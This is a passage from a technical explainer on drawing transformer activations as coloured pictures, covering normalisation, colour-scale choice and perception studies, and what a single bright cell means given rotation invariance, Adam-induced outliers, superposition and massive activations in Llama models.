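| All layers | 1 | Any two cells | Small differences, if some values are huge and the scale is linear |
| One coordinate, over reference texts | 4,096 per layer | How unusual each value is for its coordinate | Whatever is the same in every text |

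Separate scaling for each layer makes the layers' sizes incomparable. Suppose every activation in one layer is $a$ times its counterpart in another layer, plus a constant $b$, with $a$ positive. Min-max scaling then gives

$$\frac{(ax + b) - (ax_{\min} + b)}{(ax_{\max} + b) - (ax_{\min} + b)} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The two layers get exactly the same colours, whether $a$ is 2 or 2,000. The same is true of z-scores.

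Scaling each layer separately can also show a change that did not happen. Sun and colleagues found that the massive activations of Llama-2-7B first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. If the largest magnitude in layer 1 is 5, an activation of 0.5 gets colour 25 in that layer and colour 0 in layer 2, where the maximum is about 2,600. At most four new large values therefore make almost every cell go dark between the two layers, which looks as if layer 2 had switched off most of the coordinates.

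A single scale for all layers avoids both errors, but with min-max scaling it makes layer 1 as dark as the others. A shared scale with a signed logarithm works better for a layers × coordinates picture, where readers will compare one row with the next.

Z-scores per coordinate answer a different question, namely how this text differs from other texts. For each coordinate $k$, someone first runs the model on a reference set of texts and computes a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The picture then shows

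$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Colouring by z-score hides whatever stays constant across the reference texts. In measurements by Sun and colleagues, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0. If it is 2,600 for a new text, its z-score is 0.3 and its cell looks unremarkable. The activation at the median position had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a value of 0.8 gets a z-score of 2 and a much stronger colour. Someone who saw only this picture would overlook the largest activation in the layer, even though the model stops working when it and the other massive activations are set to zero.

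This calculation assumes that the reference values come from the same token position. In Llama-2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, where the largest averages −1,277.5. If someone computes the mean and standard deviation over all tokens of a 4,096-token text, that one value raises the coordinate's standard deviation to about 20. A value of 2 at any other token then has a z-score of about 0.1. The first token stands out and the coordinate looks flat at all the others, which is the opposite of the result with a reference set of first tokens.

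Comparing models raises the same problem on a larger scale. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured maximum magnitudes of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. On a shared min-max scale, one colour would cover about 31 units, and the whole Llama picture would use two colours.

These maxima depend on which tokens researchers record. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were studying, while Raman and colleagues found a value of −300.5 at the first token of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of tokens probably explains the difference, since the first token of a Llama prompt is normally a special marker rather than a word.

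### Sequential, diverging and rainbow scales

After normalisation, the colour scale turns each number into a colour. (Some tools instead compute three numbers per token and use them as amounts of red, green and blue.) Most activation pictures need one of two kinds of scale.

A sequential scale changes steadily between dark and light. It may use a single hue, such as blue, or several, such as the purple, green and yellow of the popular viridis scale. Sequential scales suit magnitudes, which start at zero and only increase. A diverging scale has a pale middle and a different hue on each side, for example blue for negative, white for zero and red for positive.

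Signs can matter a great deal in the residual stream, because a later sublayer can cancel what an earlier one added. Raman and colleagues found a massive activation of −9,057 in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B and one of 9,178 in the second-to-last layer, at the same token and coordinate. They concluded that the late value suppresses the early one. A colour map showing only magnitudes would give the two additions almost the same colour.

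A diverging scale only works if its middle colour stands for zero, which symmetric scaling ensures. With min-max scaling from −1,507 to 2,557, white would mean 525, and zero would be light blue. Since nearly all activations are close to zero, almost the whole picture would be light blue and look negative.

A rainbow scale runs through blue, green, yellow and red. Jet, a common version, was for a long time the default in scientific software. Borland and Taylor (2007), in *Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful*, inspected nine visualisation programs and found a rainbow default in eight. They make three objections:

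- **Order.** People asked to sort grey paint chips go from dark to light or from light to dark. Given red, green, yellow and blue chips, they choose various orders, and some sort them alphabetically.
- **Detail.** Large parts of the scale have nearly constant brightness, so small differences within one hue are hard to see.
- **False edges.** The scale seems to consist of separate bands. A smooth change in the data can look like a sudden jump where green turns to yellow.

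The false edges could easily mislead someone looking at activations. The values of a layer's coordinates might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a rainbow scale would make them appear to fall into blue, green and red groups.

Designers of colour scales try to avoid such effects through perceptual uniformity, which means that equal differences in the data look equally large everywhere on the scale. To measure this, they describe each colour by its lightness $L$, its position $a$ between green and red, and its position $b$ between blue and yellow. Two colours differ by some amount on each of these measures, written $\Delta L$, $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$. A simple estimate of how different they look combines the three into one distance:

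$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\Delta L^2 + \Delta a^2 + \Delta b^2}$$

In a uniform scale, this distance is the same for every pair of neighbouring colours. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) reports that uneven scales such as jet can distort values by more than 7% of the displayed range. For activations clipped to the range −1.1 to 1.1, this would be an error of about 0.15, or about three quarters of the median magnitude of 0.2.

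The formula is only an approximation for small cells. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023), in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, note that the smallest difference people can detect also depends on the size of the coloured area and the colours around it. The smaller a feature is, the more its visibility depends on brightness rather than hue. A picture with 768 columns has cells only one or two pixels wide on many screens, so it needs a scale with large differences in brightness.

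### Colour blindness and neighbouring colours

Crameri and colleagues report that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency. The most common forms affect red and green, so a diverging scale from red to green can make positive and negative activations look the same. Scales from blue to red or blue to orange are safer.

A scale that gets steadily lighter remains readable in a black-and-white print, but a diverging scale does not, because both ends turn dark grey and readers can't tell positive values from negative ones. Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow (2018), in *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency*, designed the cividis scale for readers with and without a colour vision deficiency. According to Crameri and colleagues, it looks almost the same to people with red–green deficiencies as to everyone else.

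Readers with normal vision also misjudge colours, because a cell looks lighter next to dark cells and darker next to light ones. Borland and Taylor cite errors of up to 20% of the scale for shades of grey. On a grey scale from 0 to 1.1, the error could reach 0.22, more than the median activation.

This effect is awkward for a folded vector because a cell's neighbours depend on the arbitrary numbering of the coordinates and on the width of the grid. The same activation in the same colour can therefore look different at width 64 and at width 32. Crameri and colleagues warn that colours in a heatmap can look different when the tiles touch than when there are gaps between them. Small gaps are practical for a 64 by 64 grid, but a picture with thousands of columns has no room for them.

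### How well people read values from colours

The advice against rainbow scales comes mostly from what researchers know about vision in general. Experiments on actual tasks have produced more mixed results, and several favour rainbow scales.

Khairi Reda, a visualisation researcher, and co-workers tested people on three tasks. In *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*, Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi (2018) showed 90 people maps of artificial terrain with a colour bar and asked them to click on a point at a given height. In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) showed 180 people sets of four maps and asked which one did not belong, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda put two odd maps among six, one with a different overall layout and the other with differences in some small, faint shapes, and recorded which one people noticed.

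| Task and measure | Single hue | Several hues, steadily lighter | Diverging | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a height: error, with greyscale as 1 (Reda and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Finding the odd map: correct answers (Reda and Szafir) | 63.3% | 67.4% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Two odd maps: share of successful answers that chose the different layout (Reda) | 50.2% | 59.6% | 77.8% | 87.2% |

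People's errors in finding a height were about five times smaller with a rainbow than with greyscale. Reda and colleagues call this a reduction of 2.3 "orders of magnitude", which would normally mean a factor of 200, but they use base-2 logarithms. The rainbow probably does better because a colour bar with many hues is easier to match. Someone can look for a particular shade of orange, while a medium grey looks lighter or darker depending on what surrounds it.

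The differences in finding the odd map were much smaller. Reda and Szafir explain them by how many colours people can name in a scale, since names such as "yellow" and "green" help people divide a map into areas and compare them. To check whether the rainbow's apparent edges lead people to see differences that do not exist, they ran a second experiment with 60 participants, in which half of the sets contained no odd map. People did not report significantly more false differences with the rainbow, and they found more of the real ones than with a single-hue or viridis scale. Reda and Szafir caution that false edges could still mislead someone who studies a single image.

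Reda's results suggest that a rainbow scale also has a drawback, because it draws attention to the overall layout and people then notice fewer small, local changes. In an activation picture, a rainbow might help to show that a whole layer has shifted, but make a faint change in a few cells easier to miss. Reda also let people switch between a blue scale and a blue–orange one. People who often switched found 63.7% of the odd maps, while those who rarely or never did found 38.3%. The participants chose whether to switch, and those who did also spent more time on each set, so switching may not account for the entire difference. Still, drawing the same activations in two colour scales takes almost no extra work.

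The evidence on fine patterns is mixed. Reda and colleagues asked 165 people to match a line between two points on a map to its height profile. On the most detailed maps, only two diverging scales reliably helped, and the rainbow was no better than greyscale. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures*, by contrast, shows a test pattern whose fine details are harder to see in a rainbow and a diverging scale than in a sequential purple one. This is a single illustration, not an experiment. It also uses a different diverging scale, and such scales vary in how much their brightness changes.

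Reda and Szafir cite two other studies in which people were less accurate with a rainbow scale. Doctors diagnosed heart disease less accurately with a rainbow than with a diverging scale, and climate scientists estimated average values less accurately with a rainbow than with a sequential scale. *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance* (Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues, 2018), the second of these studies, started from the observation that climate scientists continue to prefer rainbows. People often want to estimate averages from activation pictures too, for instance to judge whether one layer is more active than another.

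Ware and colleagues, who had all previously advised against rainbow colour maps, now think that well-designed ones can be useful. They object to a popular demonstration in which Crameri and colleagues recolour a portrait of Marie Curie. The face looks wrong in jet, but people recognise faces partly from shading, and maps of temperatures or activations have no shading to lose. Newer rainbow scales, such as Google's Turbo, change in brightness more smoothly than jet.

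All of Reda's maps were smooth, with hills and valleys extending over many pixels. Neighbouring coordinates in a folded vector can have unrelated values, so the findings about patterns may not carry over. The finding about reading values is more likely to carry over, because the ranking of the scales was the same for smooth and detailed maps. But the task was to click on any point of the right height, which is easier than reading the value of one particular cell.

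For magnitudes, a reasonable default is a sequential scale with several distinct hues. Plasma, which gets steadily lighter from dark blue through purple and orange to yellow, reached 68.6% in the odd-map task, compared with 70.3% for the best rainbow. Signed activations need a diverging scale. If exact numbers matter, the picture should display a cell's value when someone points at it, because reading values by eye is imprecise with any colour scale.

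### What a caption needs to contain

A colour bar is the minimum. Crameri and colleagues compare leaving it out to drawing a graph without axis labels. But a bar labelled "0 to 1" gives only the rescaled values, and recovering the activations takes more information:

- the model, the prompt, and the kind of activation, including the layer, the token and whether the values come from before or after a norm
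- the normalisation formula and its constants, such as the minimum and maximum, or $c$ and $M$
- the scope of those constants
- any clipping limits, the number of cells beyond them and the most extreme value
- the name of the colour scale and the colour that stands for zero
- the width of the grid and the order of the cells, plus any pooling or averaging

For example, a caption could read: "This map shows the residual stream of Llama-2-7B after layer 12, at the last token of 'Why did the chicken cross the'. Coordinates 0 to 4,095 are arranged in 64 rows, left to right from the top. The colour scale is a signed logarithm with c = 0.2 and runs from −2,622 to 2,622 for all layers and tokens, without clipping. Negative values are blue, zero is white and positive values are red."

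With this caption and the list of 256 colours, a program can work backwards from colour number $n$. It first computes the lower edge of that colour on the logarithmic scale, then undoes the logarithm:

$$t = \left(\frac{2n}{256} - 1\right)\ln\left(1 + \frac{2{,}622}{0.2}\right), \qquad x = \mathrm{sign}(t)\cdot 0.2\left(e^{|t|} - 1\right)$$

Using $n + 1$ in place of $n$ gives the upper edge. Colour 137 covers activations between 0.19 and 0.22, and colour 255 covers those between about 2,435 and 2,622. With clipping, the end colours would give only a limit, such as "1.1 or more".

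Some normalisations have too many constants for a caption. Separate min-max scaling for 32 layers requires 32 minima and 32 maxima, which could go next to the rows. Z-scores per coordinate require 4,096 means and 4,096 standard deviations for each layer, so the caption should describe the reference texts and token positions and include a download link for the constants.

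## What a single coloured cell stands for

Suppose cell 417 of an activation picture is much brighter than most others. A reader can use the constants in the caption to recover its value, say 8.3. Any further interpretation depends on whether the cell represents a neuron in an MLP sublayer or a coordinate of the residual stream.

An activation vector is like an arrow, and its entries depend on the axes used to describe it. An arrow on a sheet of paper might have the entries (1, 1) if the axes run along the edges of the sheet, and (1.41, 0) if the first axis runs along the arrow. A set of axes is called a basis, and a basis is privileged if the architecture or the training makes it special. Without a privileged basis, a single entry is no more informative than a random mixture of all the entries.

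### Why neurons have a privileged basis

In an MLP sublayer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's entry separately, so it matters which axes the entries refer to. A small example uses ReLU, a simpler relative of GPT-2's GELU that replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons receive (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees with the matrix

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

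The same input becomes (0, −1.41). ReLU turns this into (0, 0), which stays (0, 0) when the axes are turned back. The two routes give different answers, so rotating a network's neurons would change what it computes.

The proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) allows any rotation of the residual stream but only a reordering of the neurons, so neuron 417 is a real part of the computation.

### The rotation argument

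No nonlinear function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one by one. Sublayers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so the whole stream can be rotated without changing the model's output. A rotation here is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which leaves the length of every vector unchanged. This definition also includes mirror images. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) state the result as a theorem in *SliceGPT*. The argument has six steps, where $W_{in}$ is any matrix that reads from the stream and $W_{out}$ is any matrix that writes to it.

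1. **The norm's learned scales can move into the weights.** RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its scale $\gamma_k$, and a reading matrix comes next. Since $W_{in}(\gamma \odot z) = (W_{in}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,z$, one new matrix can do both. LayerNorm's learned offsets move into the constants that the sublayer adds.
2. **So can LayerNorm's mean subtraction.** *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this step singles out one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. The matrix $M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts a vector's mean. Applying $M$ to the embeddings and to everything the sublayers write keeps the mean of the stream at zero, so the norm has nothing left to subtract.
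3. **The division that remains does not depend on the axes.** Write $N(z)$ for $z$ divided by its root mean square. A rotation does not change the length of $z$, so $N(Qz) = Q\,N(z)$.
4. **Reading matrices can undo the rotation.** Replace $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}Q^\top$. Then $W_{in}Q^\top N(Qx) = W_{in}Q^\top Q\,N(x) = W_{in}N(x)$, so every query, key, value and neuron is the same as before.
5. **Writing matrices can apply it.** Replace $W_{out}$ with $QW_{out}$. If $h$ is what the sublayer has computed, the new stream is $Qx + QW_{out}h = Q(x + W_{out}h)$, which is the old stream rotated.
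6. **The two ends of the model can match.** Rotate the embeddings at the start and multiply the unembedding matrix by $Q^\top$ at the end. All the scores for the next token are then the same as in the original model.

Reordering the coordinates is a special case. A reordering moves a bright cell somewhere else, but a general rotation can make it disappear. Take a model with four coordinates and the scaled Hadamard matrix

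$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

It turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1). Both vectors have length 2. If a later layer reads the first vector with the weights (3, 0, 0, 0), it gets 3 × 2 = 6. It also gets 6 if it reads the second vector with the adjusted weights (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5).

Folded into a 2 by 2 grid, the first vector has one bright cell and the second has four equal ones. The other three vectors with a single 2 turn into patterns as well:

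| Original vector | Rotated vector | Rotated picture |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | one even colour |
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | vertical stripes |
| (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | horizontal stripes |
| (0, 0, 0, 2) | (1, −1, −1, 1) | checkerboard |

The same construction works for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-2-7B. A single activation of 2,622 would become 4,096 activations of about 41 or −41, since 2,622 divided by 64 (the square root of 4,096) is about 41. The brightest cell would disappear from the picture, but the model would still predict the same words.

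Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They rotated a trained language model with 200 million parameters, whose norm has no preferred axes. The original model's loss was about 3.02. Random rotations raised it slightly on average because of rounding errors, but the increase was far smaller than the difference in loss between two training runs with different random starts.

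Engineers now use such rotations to compress models. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its axes follow the directions in which activations vary most, then deletes the axes with little variation. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2-70B while preserving 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses randomised Hadamard matrices to remove extreme values before rounding activations to 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. Its plots of the activations entering the MLP in the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B show a few coordinates far larger than the rest before the rotation and none after it.

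QuaRot also rotates the neurons' values, but this takes an extra calculation each time the model runs, because the rotation has to come after the nonlinear function has acted on the original neurons. The rotation of the stream is built into the weights, so it adds no calculation when the model runs.

Rotated versions of a model are equivalent only if their numbers are stored precisely. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) applied 100 random rotations to Llama-2-7B and rounded each version to 4 bits. The best version was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. The choice of axes affects which information is lost in coarse rounding, and much the same is true when activations are drawn in 256 colours.

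### How training can favour certain axes

The rotation argument shows that a trained model would work equally well with other axes. Training can still favour particular axes, and the evidence indicates that it does.

Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For a vector of $d$ entries with a mean near zero,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2\right)^2}$$

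If a model stored its features in random directions, each coordinate would be a sum of many small contributions, so the coordinates would look normally distributed and have a kurtosis of about 3. A $d$-dimensional vector with only one non-zero entry has a kurtosis of $d$. In the models Elhage and colleagues trained, kurtosis was far above 3, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, with unusually large values. After a random rotation, kurtosis was almost exactly 3. Liu and colleagues found the same in Llama-2-7B, where rotation reduced kurtosis from over 200 in many layers to about 3.

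To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues removed the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes, but the large values remained. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers, which learned just as well but had no large values in the stream. The large values appeared instead in the axes the sublayers used for their calculations when all sublayers shared one rotation, and only small traces were left when each had its own. Transformers therefore do not need a privileged basis in the stream, but ordinary training produces one.

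Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the most common training algorithm for transformers. Training repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how the error depends on each weight, and then adjusts the weights. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each weight's gradient. If two weights have the gradient (4, 1), Adam's step has the direction (1, 1). If the axes are turned with the matrix $R$ from above, the gradient becomes (3.54, −2.12) and the step becomes (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes, a different direction. Plain gradient descent moves along (4, 1) in both cases. Since every weight that writes to the stream belongs to one coordinate, Adam treats the coordinates differently from other directions.

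Two later experiments compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no preferred axes. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) used each method to train the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They concluded that Adam is the primary cause of the privileged basis.

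In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its running estimates. They trained a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model in several ways, always with a modified softmax in the attention heads. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training algorithm | Learned scales in the norm | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
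|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one for all coordinates | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | one for all coordinates | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | one for all coordinates | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | one for all coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The last row suggests that Adam is not the only cause of the large values. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own scale again, as in Llama 2, the large values returned despite the rotated gradients. They also returned, with a kurtosis of 323, when the attention heads used the ordinary softmax again.

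He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, likewise found more than one cause. In a model with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes, cut their kurtosis measure from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping Adam but removing the norms, with a few other changes, cut it to 12.0. Norms without learned scales still produced large values under Adam. They think the extreme values in large models come from an interaction between the norms and the training algorithm.

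These experiments explain why a few coordinates are so bright, but not what those coordinates represent. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the brightest ones are a by-product of training and do not correspond to anything in the text, because the same coordinates stand out for every input. A model can still need a coordinate that carries no information about the text, as Llama-2-7B needs its massive activations.

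Low kurtosis does not prove that the coordinates are meaningless. Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis could also have a kurtosis of 3 if the features were normally distributed. Kurtosis detects extreme values, and a coordinate could track a property of the text without ever taking an extreme value.

### Coordinates that persist from layer to layer

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked at whether single coordinates keep their values as a text moves through the layers. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token, before each attention and MLP sublayer. This gave 64 recordings of 4,096 coordinates per excerpt. For each coordinate, they then computed the correlation across excerpts between one recording and the next.

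The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increased in later ones. Coordinates also tended to keep their sign. Fernando and Guitchounts call this continuity unexpected because they assume that the stream has no privileged basis.

The additions in the residual stream can explain much of this continuity, however. If a sublayer's addition is uncorrelated with the previous value, and its standard deviation across texts is $\rho$ times as large, the correlation between the old and the new value is

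$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.75$, $r$ is already 0.8. The formula applies to any fixed direction in the stream, so rotated coordinates would probably persist similarly. Fernando and Guitchounts do not report how their correlations compare with those for rotated coordinates.

Their result supports the view that when column 417 of a layers × coordinates picture stays bright over many layers, the later values are largely carried over from the earlier ones. Twenty bright cells in that column are therefore not 20 separate findings. But this continuity is no evidence that coordinate 417 has a meaning of its own.

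### Testing the original axes against rotated ones

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made the missing comparison, though for a different property. They asked whether single coordinates in one model match single coordinates in another better than random directions do. Their 12 models include GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and three Mamba models, which have a residual stream but no attention.

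The procedure compares the activations of two models on the same 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, it uses some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measures the pair's correlation on the remaining sentences. Next, it rotates one model's activations at random and repeats the search. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. Finally, it searches for the rotation that gives the best possible match.

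The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models. They also did better when coordinates were matched to the brain activity of people reading the same sentences, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. The same was true when coordinates were matched to properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses. The best rotation did much better than the original axes every time.

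de Varda and colleagues left out the first token, as well as final punctuation marks, because their enormous activations had inflated the results. The effect therefore does not come only from the massive activations there. In five sizes of the Pythia model, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training (0.003 on average) and grew to 0.014 by the end.

This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary coordinate is slightly more than an arbitrary slice of the vector, but it gives little support for reading coordinates one at a time. A correlation of 0.27 means the matched coordinates share about 7% of their variation, and random directions correlate almost as strongly.

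### Superposition and neurons with several triggers

A model with 4,096 coordinates has only 4,096 axes, however they are rotated. It may need to represent far more features than that, which it can do through superposition, by giving features overlapping directions.

Two coordinates are enough to show how three features can share a space. Suppose a model represents French text, legal text and computer code by three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

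$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. For legal text alone, the vector is $b$, and its dot products with $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Replacing the negative values with zero leaves only the legal feature, at full strength.

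| Features present | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | What a later layer reads (French, legal, code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| legal | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| code | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and legal | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one feature at a time, gives weaker signals for two and fails for three, so it suits features that are rarely present together. The cells are much harder to read than the features. A value of −0.5 in cell 1 could mean legal text or code, and a blank picture could mean that no feature is present or that all three are. Rotating the axes does not help, because the axes are 90 degrees apart and the features are 120 degrees apart, so at most one feature can lie on an axis.

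Neurons can be just as ambiguous, despite their privileged basis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, one of 512 in a one-layer transformer, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Superposition is one possible explanation. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger number of features, and found these features easier to interpret than the neurons.

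A neuron can also have several triggers without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

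$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to split its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model towards the neuron with two unrelated triggers. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

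Llama-style models add another ambiguity because each neuron value is the product of two numbers. One of them, the gate, first passes through a nonlinear function called Swish, which turns negative inputs into small negative outputs. A positive neuron value can therefore come from two positive numbers or two negative ones. For example, a gate of 1 and a second number of 1.52 give about 1.11, and so do a gate of −1.28 and a second number of −4.

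Gerstner and Schütze (2026) show in *GLUScope* that the difference can matter. They examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector is closely aligned with the word "again". When the gate and the second number were both negative, as they were for 17% of tokens, the strongest examples were places where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". When both were positive, they found no obvious pattern. An activation picture would give both cases the same hue. For 68% of tokens, the gate was positive and the second number was negative, and the strongest examples usually came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

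### What follows from a bright cell

If cell 417 stands for a neuron, a bright colour means the MLP is adding a large multiple of that neuron's output vector to the stream at this token. Anyone with the weights can look up that vector and see which words it makes more likely. But a brighter neuron doesn't necessarily have more influence, because output vectors differ in length. A neuron with a value of 8 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 4, while a neuron with a value of 3 and an output vector of length 2 adds one of length 6.

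To find out what activates the neuron, someone has to collect many texts that activate it. These texts usually reveal several triggers, and the neuron's value alone does not show which one is present. Two prompts that activate the neuron from *Towards Monosemanticity* could be as unrelated as a Korean text and an HTTP request.

If cell 417 is a coordinate, a bright cell means that the residual stream has a large component along one axis, put there by the embedding or some earlier sublayer. A coordinate that is equally bright for every text reflects the model rather than the prompt. If it is bright for one prompt and dark for another, the model's state differs between the two, but probably in many other coordinates as well.

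The claim that coordinate 417 represents legal text, for example, needs two further checks. The first is to test it on new texts, because a model has so many coordinates that some will fit by luck. With 100 texts and 4,096 independent coordinates unrelated to legal text, the best one would still correlate at nearly 0.4 with whether a text is legal. The second check is to rotate the activations at random and search again. If the best rotated coordinate predicts legal text equally well on new texts, the model may well represent legal text, but coordinate 417 has no special role in it.

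## Patterns that activation pictures have shown

People have found real patterns by looking at activations, even though single cells are hard to interpret. In the best-supported cases, they saw something unusual in a picture, then checked it on many more inputs or changed the activations to see what happened.

### Coloured text from recurrent networks

Researchers were plotting activations before transformers existed. Recurrent networks read a text one piece at a time and update a hidden vector after each piece. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace such pictures back to Jeffrey Elman, who trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences around 1990. Elman plotted the hidden units over time and saw that they followed grammatical relations such as agreement. The survey also includes a later heatmap, with negative values in blue and positive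 ones in red, of a neuron whose value depends on a word's position in the sentence.

The best-known examples come from Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells, to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They then printed passages of text and coloured each character by the value of one cell, from red for −1 to blue for +1. (This is the reverse of the colours in Belinkov and Glass's heatmap, so the two are easy to misread side by side.)

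Several cells had an obvious pattern. One started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break, so it tracked line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets of an "if" statement. Another grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

These pictures avoid two of the problems with folded vectors. The text itself is the layout, so neighbouring characters in the picture are neighbours in the input. An LSTM's memory cells also have a privileged basis, because the network updates each one separately:

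$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the list of memory cells after character $t$, $g_t$ holds possible new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1. If a cell's entry in $f_t$ stays near 1 and its entry in $i_t$ stays near 0, the cell keeps its value, as it must to remember an open quotation mark.

One cell tracked quotations of about 230 characters, although training could send error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells first learn from short quotations and then also work on longer ones. Their best network for *War and Peace* predicted better than a model given only the previous 20 characters (a loss of 1.077 against 1.195), especially on characters that depend on distant text. The comparison shows that the network uses distant text, but not that it uses these cells to do so. Belinkov and Glass note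 that evaluations of visualisations are often limited to a few examples.

### Two bright coordinates in Llama-2-7B

Massive activations are the clearest pattern found in plots of a transformer's residual stream. Sun and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on short sentences and plotted one middle layer in three dimensions, with tokens on one axis, coordinates on another and magnitude as height. Each chart is almost flat except for up to four spikes, all in coordinates 1415 and 2533. In a 64 by 64 grid, counting from zero, these are at row 22, column 7 and row 39, column 37.

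The spikes occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A text with neither a full stop nor a line break has only two. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Other models have such activations in different places:

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
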